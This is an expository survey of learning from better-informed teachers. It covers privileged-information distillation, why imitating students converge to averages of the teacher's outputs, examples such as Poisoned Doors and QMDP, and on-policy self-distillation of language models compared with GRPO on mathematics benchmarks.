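This experiment includes a control that the CIFAR-10 experiment lacked, a teacher that reads only x and so has no privileged information. It labels the same extra cases as the other teachers but barely helps the student, so the gain in the last row comes mostly from x\*.

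On Amazon's search logs, Yang and colleagues trained three teachers to predict purchases, each with a different privileged feature. The scores are relative to a model without a teacher:

| Privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Product's position in the list | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the shopper clicked on it | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the shopper put it in the basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

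The basket teacher is the best of the three but produced the worst student. The students' scores are close and have no error margins, so their order may be chance. It is much clearer that nearly doubling the teacher's score, from 1.182 to 2.121, made almost no difference to the student's score. Averaging the losses from all three teachers gave the best student, at 1.112.

A linear model helps to explain where the benefit comes from. Let y = x·w + x\*·v + noise, where x and x\* are independent and the noise has variance σ². The student can never predict the x\*·v part, which makes it harder to estimate w. With d features in x and n labelled cases, the expected squared error in w is of order

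d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/n without a teacher

With a PFD teacher and m further cases that have x and x\* but no label, it is of order

dσ²/n + d‖v‖²/(n + m)

plus a small remainder. Take d = 10, σ² = 1, ‖v‖² = 9, n = 1,000 and m = 9,000. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.019, even though x says nothing about x\*. The teacher has learned how x\* affects y, and over 10,000 cases those effects largely average out.

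In this model, the teacher makes a difference only if there are unlabelled cases. If m = 0, fitting the teacher's predictions to x gives exactly the same weights as fitting y to x. Shops have plenty of unlabelled cases, since most searches end without a purchase.

Yang and colleagues also varied how well a single artificial x\* predicted the label. As x\* became more predictive, the student first improved and then got worse. They suggest that a very predictive x\* lets the teacher reproduce even the random part of y. If x\* equals y, the teacher just repeats the labels. Their second theorem shows a similar rise and fall, but there the cause is that each additional privileged feature gives the teacher another weight to estimate from the same n cases. That is a good argument against adding weak features, but it does not explain the experiment, which used only one privileged feature.

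### One network with two heads

TRAM, the method Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Transfer and Marginalize*, does not use a separate teacher. It trains a single network with two output heads on top of shared layers, only one of which receives x\*. The shared layers learn with the help of x\*, and the head without it learns to approximate the conditional expectation given x, a step called marginalizing over x\*.

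Computing this average directly would require a model of x\* given x, but TRAM avoids the need for one. At test time, it uses only the head that does not take x\* as input.

The main application is training on noisy labels. If x\* identifies the annotator, the network can use it to fit a careless annotator's strange labels without distorting the shared layers. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) tracks each head's accuracy separately on correctly and wrongly labelled training images. If x\* works as intended, only the head that receives it should fit the wrong labels.

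*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024) disputes this account of TRAM. It revisits a synthetic problem in which an annotator answers at random 30% of the time and x\* marks those answers. With enough training, TRAM and an ordinary network both converged to the average of all the labels, including the random ones, rather than to the true curve. TRAM learned faster, but the paper attributes this to the architecture, based on a run with zeros in place of x\*. The problem has only one input variable, so the result leaves open whether x\* contributes more on real images.

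## What the student converges to: the average of the teacher's answers

With enough data, a student that copies a better-informed teacher learns to average the teacher's answers over all the cases the student can't tell apart. The loss function determines the kind of average. In some tasks, averaging makes the student do far worse than it could with the information it has.

### Why the student averages

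The policy averaging proposition of Weihs and colleagues makes two assumptions. The student can represent every policy that depends only on x, and training finds the policy with the lowest expected cross-entropy. The student's output for each x is then the conditional expectation of the teacher's output p:

q(x) = E[p | x], or p̄ for short

To prove this, take all the training cases that share one x. The teacher's output varies among them because x\* does, but the student has to give the same q every time. Since log qₖ is the same in all these cases, averaging the loss over them only averages the teacher's probabilities:

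E[−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ | x] = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log qₖ = H(p̄, q) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

The student cannot change H(p̄). The KL term is zero if q = p̄ and positive otherwise, so p̄ is the best output for this x. The student can choose its output for each x separately, so the same argument applies to every x.

The average p̄ weights each case by how often it occurs in training, so it can change with the source of the training data. A student too small to compute p̄ will only approximate it.

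### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, work out how much loss remains when the student has learned the average perfectly. Their proof splits the logarithm in the forward KL by multiplying and dividing by p̄ₖ:

E[KL(p‖q) | x] = E[Σₖ pₖ log (pₖ / p̄ₖ) | x] + E[Σₖ pₖ log (p̄ₖ / qₖ) | x]

The left-hand sum is the average divergence of the teacher's individual answers from their own mean. This is the mutual information between the teacher's action A and the information the student lacks. In the right-hand sum, the average again applies only to pₖ, which leaves KL(p̄‖q). Therefore

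imitation loss = I(A; X\* | X = x) + KL(p̄‖q)

Training can reduce KL(p̄‖q) to zero. The mutual information does not depend on q, so the loss cannot fall below it. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) derives the same formula and describes this minimum as disagreement among teachers who have each read a different solution. The minimum is zero only if all the teachers give the same answer.

Suppose the archive contains 100 Mondays that look alike. On 60 of them the Thursday forecast gave a 95% chance of rain, and on the other 40 it gave 5%. The student converges to

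0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

The entropy of a 59% forecast is 0.68 nats, and that of a 95% or 5% forecast is 0.20 nats (nats are the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits). The floor is the difference, 0.48 nats. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that, in general, the averaged answer is at least as uncertain as the teacher's answers are on average.

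A student that always forecasts 95% has a loss of 1.06 nats, while one that always forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.49, barely above the floor. An engineer looking only at the training loss could therefore hardly tell a student that had learned the right average from one that had learned nothing.

Three qualifications apply to the claim that training cannot remove the floor.

- The floor is fixed for each observation, but a student that produces its own training sequences can change which observations it meets. In the corridor, for instance, the floor disappears once an end is in view.
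- If the teacher is a copy of the student and engineers update it during training, the floor moves with it.
- A student can memorise. If every training problem is different and comes with one solution, no two cases look alike, and a large enough network could match the teacher exactly on all of them. Yang and colleagues reply that the solution is still uncertain from the student's point of view. That is a reasonable description of new problems, but it doesn't guarantee a floor on the training set.

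Yang and colleagues also compared OPSD with ordinary distillation experimentally. When a separate model taught the student from the same prompt, the KL between teacher and student fell steadily. Under OPSD, it dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its initial level. They attribute the plateau to the floor, and argue that training on the remaining loss teaches the student to act as if it had seen the solution.

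The plateau fits the theory, but the mutual information itself was not measured. Measurements by Hossain and colleagues on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggest that much of the KL can come from another source. The prompt template accounted for 55% of the gap between teacher and student, and the content of the solution for only 30%. A template shared by every problem contains no information about any one solution, so a student could in principle learn its effect.

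Hossain and colleagues also looked for where the solution matters most. They cut off the student's attempts partway and let either the student or the teacher continue. When the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. When it had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage was much larger on the failed attempts, but the KL between teacher and student was lower there (0.18 against 0.27). A teacher's advantage in success rate is therefore at best an indirect sign of how much of its output the student cannot match.

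### Other losses give other averages

The decomposition holds for the forward KL but not for the reverse KL. Let pⱼ be the teacher's output in hidden case j, and wⱼ the share of such cases. The average reverse KL is then

Σⱼ wⱼ KL(q‖pⱼ) = KL(q‖g) − log c

where g is the normalised geometric mean of the teacher's outputs:

gₖ = (1/c) Πⱼ pⱼₖ^wⱼ, with c chosen so that the gₖ add up to 1

*Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives this as a classical result about combining several experts' probabilities. The student now converges to g instead of p̄, and the floor is −log c. Statisticians have long used both averages to merge opinions. Using the arithmetic mean is usually called linear pooling, and using the geometric mean is called logarithmic pooling (*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, 2026).

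For a yes-or-no forecast, taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the log-odds. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 5% are −2.94, so the average is 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.4 × 2.94 = 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 64%. (That the log-odds and the arithmetic mean are both 0.59 is a coincidence.)

The gap between the geometric and arithmetic means grows as the teacher becomes more confident. If the Thursday forecasts are 99.9% and 0.1%, and the proportion of rainy forecasts stays the same, the arithmetic mean is 60% and the geometric mean is 80%.

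| Loss | Kind of average | Teacher says 95% or 5% | Teacher says 99.9% or 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL or cross-entropy | arithmetic mean | 59% | 60% |
| Squared error | arithmetic mean | 59% | 60% |
| Reverse KL | normalised geometric mean | 64% | 80% |
| Absolute error | median | 95% | 99.9% |

Squared error also leads to the arithmetic mean, as *Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling* (2019) notes, but absolute error leads to the median. Raising the student's forecast from 59% to 60% brings it closer to the teacher's on 60 Mondays and takes it further away on 40, so the average absolute error falls. The same is true of every further increase until the forecast reaches 95%. The student then gives the teacher's answer for the 60 Mondays every time, and its forecast doesn't reflect the other 40.

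The floor is also limited under forward KL but not under reverse KL. Under forward KL, it cannot exceed the entropy of the hidden cases, which is 0.67 nats for a 60–40 split, however confident the teacher is. Under reverse KL, it grows with the teacher's confidence, from 0.79 nats for the 95% and 5% forecasts to 2.54 nats for the 99.9% and 0.1% ones. If the teacher is completely certain each time, as in the corridor, every student has an infinite reverse KL loss.

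Reverse KL also makes the student average the teacher's answers across hidden cases. It tends to make a student concentrate on one peak when a single teacher distribution has several, but with privileged information each hidden case has its own teacher distribution, and reverse KL penalises the student for choosing anything to which one of them gives almost no probability. Suppose that in half the cases a driving teacher gives 89% to passing an obstacle on the left, 10% to braking and 1% to passing on the right, and that in the other half left and right are swapped. Forward KL gives the student 45% for each side and 10% for braking. Reverse KL gives it a little over a third for braking and a little under a third for each side, so braking is the student's most likely action even though it is never the teacher's.

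Language models are trained with both forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL is convenient because minimising it is a form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, as *AVSD* (2026) shows. The reward for each token the student writes is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. But reverse KL can be slow to teach the student anything new. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) shows that its gradient on the student's score for a token is proportional to the student's probability for that token. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%. Forward KL then pushes that token's score up about 100 times as strongly as reverse KL does. If training stops early, this difference may matter more than the difference in where the two losses would eventually lead the student.

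Small changes to a loss can also move the optimum. Hossain and colleagues study a version of OPSD that uses forward KL but caps each vocabulary entry's contribution at 0.05, and they prove that the cap reverses the gradient on the entries it affects. If the same cap applied to the rain forecast, the student would no longer settle at 59%. At 59%, the cap would remove each Thursday forecast's pull toward the outcome it favours and leave only its weak pull toward the other. The student's forecast would start to fall, even though 60 of the 100 Thursday forecasts favoured rain.

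### What ignorance costs and what imitation costs

An imitator can do worse than its teacher for two reasons. It lacks some of the teacher's information, which would handicap any student, and it copies decisions that made sense only with that information. To separate the two effects, we can compare the imitator with the best possible student, which also sees only x but chooses its actions to maximize reward.

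Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, door 1 opens with a ten-digit code and always gives a reward of 1. The code never changes, so a student can learn it. One of the other three doors, chosen at random each game, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2.

The teacher knows where the good door is and earns 2 every time. The best possible student doesn't know, so it enters the code and earns 1. The imitator learns the average of the teacher's choices, which is a third for each of doors 2, 3 and 4 and nothing for door 1. It earns

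(2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3

The student earns 2 − 1 = 1 less than the teacher because it lacks the teacher's information, and another 1 − (−2/3) = 5/3 less because it imitates the teacher. More data or longer training would not reduce either difference. A different training method could remove the second, because the student has all the information it needs to earn 1.

Trained imitators scored −0.59 in Weihs and colleagues' experiments. That is close to the prediction of −0.67, and slightly above it, as one would expect of a figure that estimates the best of ten runs. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, since a student that guesses has to find one code among 59,049. (ADVISOR, their method for combining imitation with reward, scored 1.)

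Changing the loss would not help much here. If the teacher gives the good door 97% and each of the others 1%, forward KL leaves the student with a 1% chance of choosing door 1, and reverse KL raises this only to about 7%. Both averages give door 1 little probability because the teacher never has a reason to open it.

The floor under the loss doesn't measure how much reward the student gives up by imitating the teacher either. In Poisoned Doors with a fully certain teacher, the floor is log 3, or 1.10 nats. If the reward for the bad doors were 0.9 instead of −2, the floor would be the same, but opening one of the three doors at random would give an average reward of 1.27. That is more than door 1 gives, so the student would give up nothing by imitating.

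*PAST* (2026) constructs the opposite extreme, a task in which the student doesn't need the teacher's information to succeed, but imitating the teacher leaves it failing almost every time. The student has to write a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is correct if all the digits are the same. At first it chooses each digit by a coin flip, so a ten-digit answer is correct one time in 512. The teacher has read the student's whole attempt, and at every position it recommends the attempt's last digit. If the teacher wrote the answer itself, it would always succeed. But the student's earlier digits don't predict the last one, so the teacher's average recommendation is 50–50, the same as the student's coin flips. Training therefore changes nothing, although the student could succeed every time by writing only zeros.

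### How long a coin-flipping student takes

In Poisoned Doors, the imitator makes one bad choice. In the corridor, which Weihs and colleagues call 1D-Lighthouse, it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step. The corridor runs from −N to N, and the student starts at 0 and can see i cells in each direction. A student that keeps moving in one direction therefore sees an end after N − i steps.

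The imitator goes left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If it is s cells from the start, its squared distance after the next step is (s + 1)² or (s − 1)², which average to s² + 1. The expected squared distance therefore grows by 1 per step. When the imitator first sees an end, its squared distance is (N − i)², so it takes (N − i)² steps on average to get there.

From then on the marching student and the imitator behave alike. Half the time the goal is in sight and i steps away, and half the time it is at the other end, 2N − i steps away, which averages to N. The expected totals are:

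| | Steps to the goal | N = 10, i = 2 | N = 100, i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | N | 10 | 100 |
| Best possible student | 2N − i | 18 | 198 |
| Imitator | (N − i)² + N | 74 | 9,704 |

Lacking the teacher's information at most doubles the length of the student's walk. The number of steps added by imitating the teacher grows with the square of the distance, so in long corridors imitation soon adds more steps than the missing information does.

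The calculation follows Weihs and colleagues in assuming that the student's past moves give no information about where the goal is. That is true when the student explores by choosing its own moves, but not in recordings of the teacher's walks, where an agent that has just moved right always has its goal on the right. A student that remembers its last move would learn from such recordings to pick a side at random and keep going. It would reach an end in N − i steps, but if the goal were not there, it would be in a situation that never occurs in the recordings.

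Weihs and colleagues also ran a two-dimensional version with the goal in one of a grid's four corners. They varied how far the teacher could see, and trained 25 students by behaviour cloning for each combination of teacher and student views. A teacher that sees no further than its student has to search for the goal, so it demonstrates searching. Students of these teachers came close to the best possible result, but students did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further than they could.

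But the students whose view differed most from the teacher's did not always do worst. Weihs and colleagues point out that the mix of training situations changed as the students learned, whereas the proposition assumes a fixed mix. Behaviour cloning was also unreliable when teacher and student had the same view. For one view size, only 52% of runs came within 5% of the optimum, so some of the poor results with better-informed teachers may come from difficult training rather than missing information.

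## Forecasts and actions: when the average is the right target

Policy averaging makes the student fail in Poisoned Doors, but averaging the teacher's forecasts gives a student forecaster the right probability. On the 100 Mondays that look alike, the student that copies Thursday's forecasts converges to a 59% chance of rain. Thursday's forecast is 95% in 60 of those weeks and 5% in the other 40. If these forecasts are accurate, it rains in 57 of the 60 weeks and 2 of the 40. That makes 59 rainy weeks out of 100, so 59% is the correct forecast on Monday.

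### Why a later forecast is a good target

The general rule is the *law of iterated expectations*. Let x be what the forecaster knows on Monday and x\* what arrives by Thursday. Then

E[P(rain | x, x\*) | x] = P(rain | x)

Today's correct probability is the mean of tomorrow's possible correct probabilities. If a forecaster expects on Monday that Thursday's forecast will be higher on average, Monday's forecast is too low.

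Saturday's weather has the same mean, so a student could learn 59% from the outcomes too. But the outcomes vary more. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

Var(y | x) = Var(P_Thu | x) + E[P_Thu(1 − P_Thu) | x]

Here P_Thu is the Thursday forecast. For the 100 Mondays, this gives 0.242 = 0.194 + 0.048. The 0.048 is luck that remains after Thursday, and a student trained on the forecasts doesn't have to average it out. The student therefore learns as much from about 80 Mondays with forecasts as from 100 with outcomes.

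The saving is much larger when less happens between the two forecasts. Suppose Thursday's forecast were 65% after 60 of the Mondays and 50% after the other 40. The mean would still be 59%, but the variance would be only 0.005, so Thursday's forecasts from two or three Mondays would estimate the mean as precisely as 100 outcomes. But someone must first use outcomes to make the Thursday forecasts accurate.

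### Learning from the next forecast

Sutton's temporal-difference methods deal with this by training all the forecasts together, each to match the one after it. Sutton explains the benefit with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. Learning from the outcome would rate the unfamiliar position as a win, while learning from the next position's rating gives it a 10% chance of winning, which is a better estimate because the win was mostly luck.

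Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk. A walker starts in the middle of five positions in a row and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The learner predicts, from each position, the probability that the walker will leave on the right, which ranges from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared learning from outcomes, learning from the next prediction, and mixtures of the two.

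When he repeated each training set until the predictions settled, learning purely from the next prediction had the lowest error and learning from outcomes had the highest. The outcome method fits the training data as closely as possible, including the large amount of luck in a set of only ten walks. With only one pass through the data, a mixture of the two methods did best, because learning purely from the next prediction passes information about an outcome back by just one position per pass.

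Sutton proved that, for linear predictors, the pure method converges on average to the correct probabilities when the process is *Markov*, meaning that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. He also gave a case in which the method fails, where the bad position always leads to a win if the unfamiliar position came before it. The bad position's rating doesn't depend on how the game got there, so it is the wrong target for the unfamiliar position.

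### Time series as privileged information

*Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for a similar method. The student predicts an outcome Y from a first observation X₁, and the privileged information is the series X₂, ..., X_T recorded between X₁ and Y. The algorithm, LuPTS, uses least squares to predict each observation from the one before it and Y from X_T, then chains the fitted steps together. Because every step is linear, this is the same as training a forecaster at X_T on the outcomes, training one at the previous observation on those forecasts, and so on back to X₁.

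If the system is linear and Markov, with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, LuPTS is never worse on average than ordinary least squares on X₁ and Y. The gap is

error of least squares − error of LuPTS = E[Var(θ_LS | θ_LuPTS)]

where θ_LS and θ_LuPTS are the two methods' estimated weights. A variance can't be negative, so neither can the gap. Unlike the rates in Vapnik's framework, the result holds for a training set of any given size that is large enough for least squares to work.

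The benefit of LuPTS depends on the Markov assumption. Its last forecaster uses only X_T, so it has fewer weights to estimate, but this is safe only if X₁ adds no information about the outcome once X_T is known. By contrast, in the linear model of Yang and colleagues, a teacher that used both x and x\* gave no benefit without extra unlabelled cases.

Karlsson and colleagues tested LuPTS on forecasting air pollution six hours ahead in five Chinese cities, with 200 training cases. The share of variance explained rose by 0.02 to 0.04 in four cities and stayed at 0.64 in Beijing. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs. LuPTS also improved predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would progress over 48 months, using the examinations at 12, 24 and 36 months as privileged information.

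However, LuPTS was consistently worse than least squares at forecasting pollution 24 hours ahead. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that errors in the fitted steps compound over a long chain. A relationship can also be linear from start to finish without being linear at each step. For example, if X₂ = X₁² and Y = √X₂ plus noise, with X₁ positive, least squares finds the right line but LuPTS doesn't. At 12 hours, distillation gave the best results, and a student trained on a blend of the outcomes and LuPTS's forecasts did better than LuPTS or least squares alone.

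Jung and Johansson (2022), in *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information*, extend the guarantee to nonlinear systems, provided that the learner already has the right features, up to a linear transformation. They also find that the benefit disappears once there are at least as many independent features as training cases. Each step then fits its training data exactly, so the last forecaster just reproduces the outcomes, including the part due to chance. A large neural network can also fit its training data exactly, which is a reason to use forecasts that the teacher makes for cases it was not trained on.

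Privileged information lowered the variance of the predictions in all the experiments, but it also tended to increase their bias. Generalized distillation, in a form that other researchers had proposed for time series, did not beat a student without a teacher, but a network that learned to predict the outcome from every point in the series did. So the guarantee applies to a particular way of using the later data, and other ways may not help.

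### What makes a later forecast a bad target

The student inherits the teacher's average error over the cases that look alike. Errors that cancel do no harm, but a consistent error remains however many cases there are. Suppose the Thursday forecasts are five percentage points too high after these Mondays. With n Mondays, the expected squared error of the student's average is

0.05² + 0.194/n when it learns from the forecasts

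0.242/n when it learns from the outcomes

The biased forecast and the outcome are equally good targets at n = 19 Mondays. The forecast is better with fewer Mondays, and the outcome is better with more. If the bias is one point, the two are equally good at n = 475.

The teacher has to be right on average for each x that the student can distinguish. It is not enough for it to be *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. The Taobao teacher that read only x\* could have been perfectly calibrated over all items and still have failed this test for the expensive ones. In Sutton's board game, the bad position's rating fails it.

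Selecting cases by how they turned out also invalidates the argument. Suppose an archive keeps every Monday before a rainy Saturday but only half of those before a dry one. Of the 100 Mondays, 59 rainy and 20.5 dry cases remain on average, so a student trained on the outcomes learns a 74% chance of rain. One trained on the Thursday forecasts learns 71%. More data from the same archive won't correct this. Selecting by what was known on Monday does no harm, because it doesn't change the mix of outcomes among Mondays that look alike.

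The loss matters too, because reverse KL and absolute error do not lead to the mean.

*Future-as-Label* trains a language-model forecaster on outcomes. For questions that take years to resolve, a later forecast would be an attractive substitute for the outcome. But training these forecasters is also difficult because the answer to one training question can reveal information about another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?", where the first answer reveals much about the second. According to the paper, putting the questions in date order does not fully solve the problem, because it still does not reproduce the task of forecasting further ahead.

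Training on later forecasts would leak information in the same way. A Thursday forecast reflects Wednesday's news, and a model trained on it may use that news to answer another question dated Monday. A fair test would therefore use only questions posed after the latest information reflected in any training target.

### Why averaging fails for actions

Now suppose the student has to choose an action instead of giving a probability. An organiser is choosing a venue for a fair on Saturday. The fair earns 10 if the venue suits the weather (a hall for rain, a park for sunshine) and 0 if it doesn't. In a marquee, it earns 8 in any weather.

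A teacher that has seen Thursday's forecast books the hall when the forecast is 95% and the park when it is 5%. It earns 9.5 on average and never hires the marquee. The student that imitates these bookings on Monday books the hall 60% of the time and the park 40%, which earns

0.6 × 5.9 + 0.4 × 4.1 = 5.2

The marquee would have earned 8. The average of two forecasts is a sensible forecast, so a student that had copied the teacher's forecasts instead of its bookings would have predicted a 59% chance of rain and could have calculated that the marquee was best. Averaging two bookings gives a random choice between them.

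An informed teacher never needs to hedge or search, so an average of its actions gives no weight to either, as in Poisoned Doors and the corridor.

### Averaging values instead of actions

A better-informed teacher can supply more than its favourite action. It can also say what each of the alternatives would be worth. Averaging these values gives an old approximation called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced for planning when the agent cannot see the full state:

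Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to an agent that can see the state. The agent then takes the action with the highest average value.

QMDP solves the organiser's problem as described so far, because it chooses the marquee, whose average value is 8, over the hall, whose average value is 5.9. In Poisoned Doors, it would also choose the door with the code. So averaging values can find a hedge that averaging actions misses.

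Suppose that on Monday the organiser can also pay 0.5 to keep all three venues available until Thursday, and another 0.5 to get Thursday's forecast, which is not otherwise available.

| Monday's choice | Average of the informed teacher's values | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Book the park | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Book the hall | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Hire the marquee | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wait | 9.0 | 7.5 |
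| Wait and buy the forecast | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The informed teacher would book the right venue on Thursday with or without the forecast, so under its values, buying the forecast only loses 0.5. QMDP therefore waits without buying it. On Thursday the organiser knows no more than before, hires the marquee, and gets 7.5.

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP treats all uncertainty about the state as if it disappeared after one step. This is why its values are never too low, and why waiting looks better in the table than it is. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the same criticism of a related method, hindsight optimization, because under either method's assumptions it is never worth taking an action only to learn something.

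This fails badly in the corridor. When neither end is in view, a step in either direction brings the agent one step closer to the goal in half the cases and one step further away in the other half. The averaged values are therefore tied at all these positions, so the agent has no reason to keep going in one direction. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders just as the imitator does.

### Bridge players who can see every hand

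Card-playing programs have the same problem. A common method for bridge is to deal the hidden cards at random many times, solve each deal as if all the hands were open, and choose the card that does best on average. Strong bridge and skat programs have used this method, so the approximation is often good enough.

This method goes wrong when the player has to guess. Suppose a contract depends on finding a missing queen, and the declarer can capture it from either opponent but must guess which one holds it. A declarer who could see every hand would succeed in every deal, so the program rates any play that leaves the guess for later at 100%. In practice, that play succeeds about half the time. The program therefore rejects another line of play that would work in 80% of deals.

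This error is called *strategy fusion*, because the program combines strategies for two deals when the player can't tell the deals apart and has to use one strategy for both. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) examined search algorithms for such games, with bridge as the case study. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave propose an extension of the sampling method, but still list strategy fusion among the problems that come from solving the deals with open cards.

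### Clairvoyant oracles and hindsight bias

In robotics, the teacher can be a planner that sees the whole map, which *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation* (2016) calls a *clairvoyant oracle*. In that paper, the student is a robot that chooses where to go next based on where it has been and what it measured there. It learns from the reward the oracle could still collect after each action. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) applies the same approach to exploring unknown areas and to finding a path with as little search as possible.

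An informed teacher can help even with exploration here, because the reward counts how much of the map the robot's sensors uncover. The oracle therefore visits places with a good view. But it already knows the map, so it has no reason to take a measurement that would only help to decide where to go next. A student that fits the oracle's values with squared error learns their average over all the maps consistent with its own measurements. Like QMDP, it therefore assigns no value to information that is only useful for later decisions.

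*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) considers problems where the only randomness comes from inputs that actions don't affect, such as customer demand at a shop deciding how much stock to order. Given a record of past demand, a planner can compute what the best orders would have been. In hindsight, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the most that could have been earned afterwards with full knowledge of future demand. The paper defines a *hindsight bias* for each state and time step.

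In such problems, information arrives whatever the agent does, but the teacher's values can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose Thursday's forecast is free, and the teacher has seen Saturday's actual weather. It values waiting at 10 minus the cost of keeping the venues available. The organiser will have only the forecast, so waiting is worth 9.5 minus that cost. If the cost is 0.5, waiting is better than the marquee by either valuation, and the error does no harm. If the cost is between 1.5 and 2, the teacher's values favour waiting even though the marquee is better. An equal error in the value of every option would not matter, because the ranking would stay the same.

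A student can learn the value of information by averaging, but it needs a different target. A 59% forecast alone doesn't tell the organiser whether Thursday's forecast is worth buying. After some Mondays, Thursday's forecast will be 95% or 5%. After others it will still be 59%, and buying it wastes money. For each past week, the archive can supply the value of the best booking given only Thursday's forecast. That value is 9.5 for the first kind of Monday and 8 for the second. A student that learns to predict this value from what it sees on Monday can subtract the costs and decide whether to wait.

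## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a language model learns from a copy of itself that has been given the solution. OPSD has raised scores in mathematics, science, tool use and programming, sometimes faster than reinforcement learning. It can also make a model worse at reasoning, because a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to check its work, just as the teacher in the corridor didn't need to search.

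### One training step

Zhao and colleagues start from a set of problems with reference solutions. For each problem, training goes as follows:

1. The student reads the problem and writes one answer, which stops after 1,024 tokens even if it is unfinished.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing itself. At every position in the answer, it gives its probabilities for the next token, given what the student had written up to that point.
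3. A program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position, using the forward KL over the whole vocabulary, and averages the result over the answer.
4. The optimiser changes the student's weights to reduce this average. The teacher keeps the weights that the model had before training.

Robert and Qader show that training raises or lowers the student's score for a token in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. Suppose the student has written "6(2) + 2 =" and gives 80% to "14" and 10% to "16". If the teacher gives 99% to "14", and so at most 1% to "16", training raises the student's score for "14" and lowers its score for "16". The student gets a correction like this at every token, whether or not its final answer was right.

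Zhao and colleagues found that much of the signal came from stylistic words. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average KL was 0.85 nats for words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and 0.14 for mathematical terms. They therefore introduced the cap on vocabulary entries that Hossain and colleagues later examined, which kept the model's scores from falling during training.

### Results against reinforcement learning

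The main comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem and gets a reward for each correct one. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

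Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, which are mathematics competitions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
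| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD's best scores for different competitions come from different points in training, which favors the method. The smallest model gained clearly. For the other two, OPSD's best average beats GRPO's by less than one point, and its score at step 100 is below GRPO's best. An AIME exam has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader note that changing the random seed can shift a single run's score by up to 15 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 12 attempts per question, which reduces the noise, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence.

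For each problem, OPSD trained on one answer of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO generated eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. Computing time does not fall in the same proportion. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' reasoning. The same solutions helped when given only to the teacher.

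The choice of loss also mattered. With forward KL, the smallest model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7 to 43.9 in 50 steps. With reverse KL, it rose only to 37.5, then fell to 35.0 by step 100. The small early gain with reverse KL is consistent with the calculation in *LEAF-OPD* that this loss barely changes the probabilities of tokens the student rarely uses.

The teacher's access to the solution may not explain all of the gain. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher with the solution chose how to continue from a student's mistake. Its choices were reliably better than the student's own only in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

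### Feedback instead of a solution

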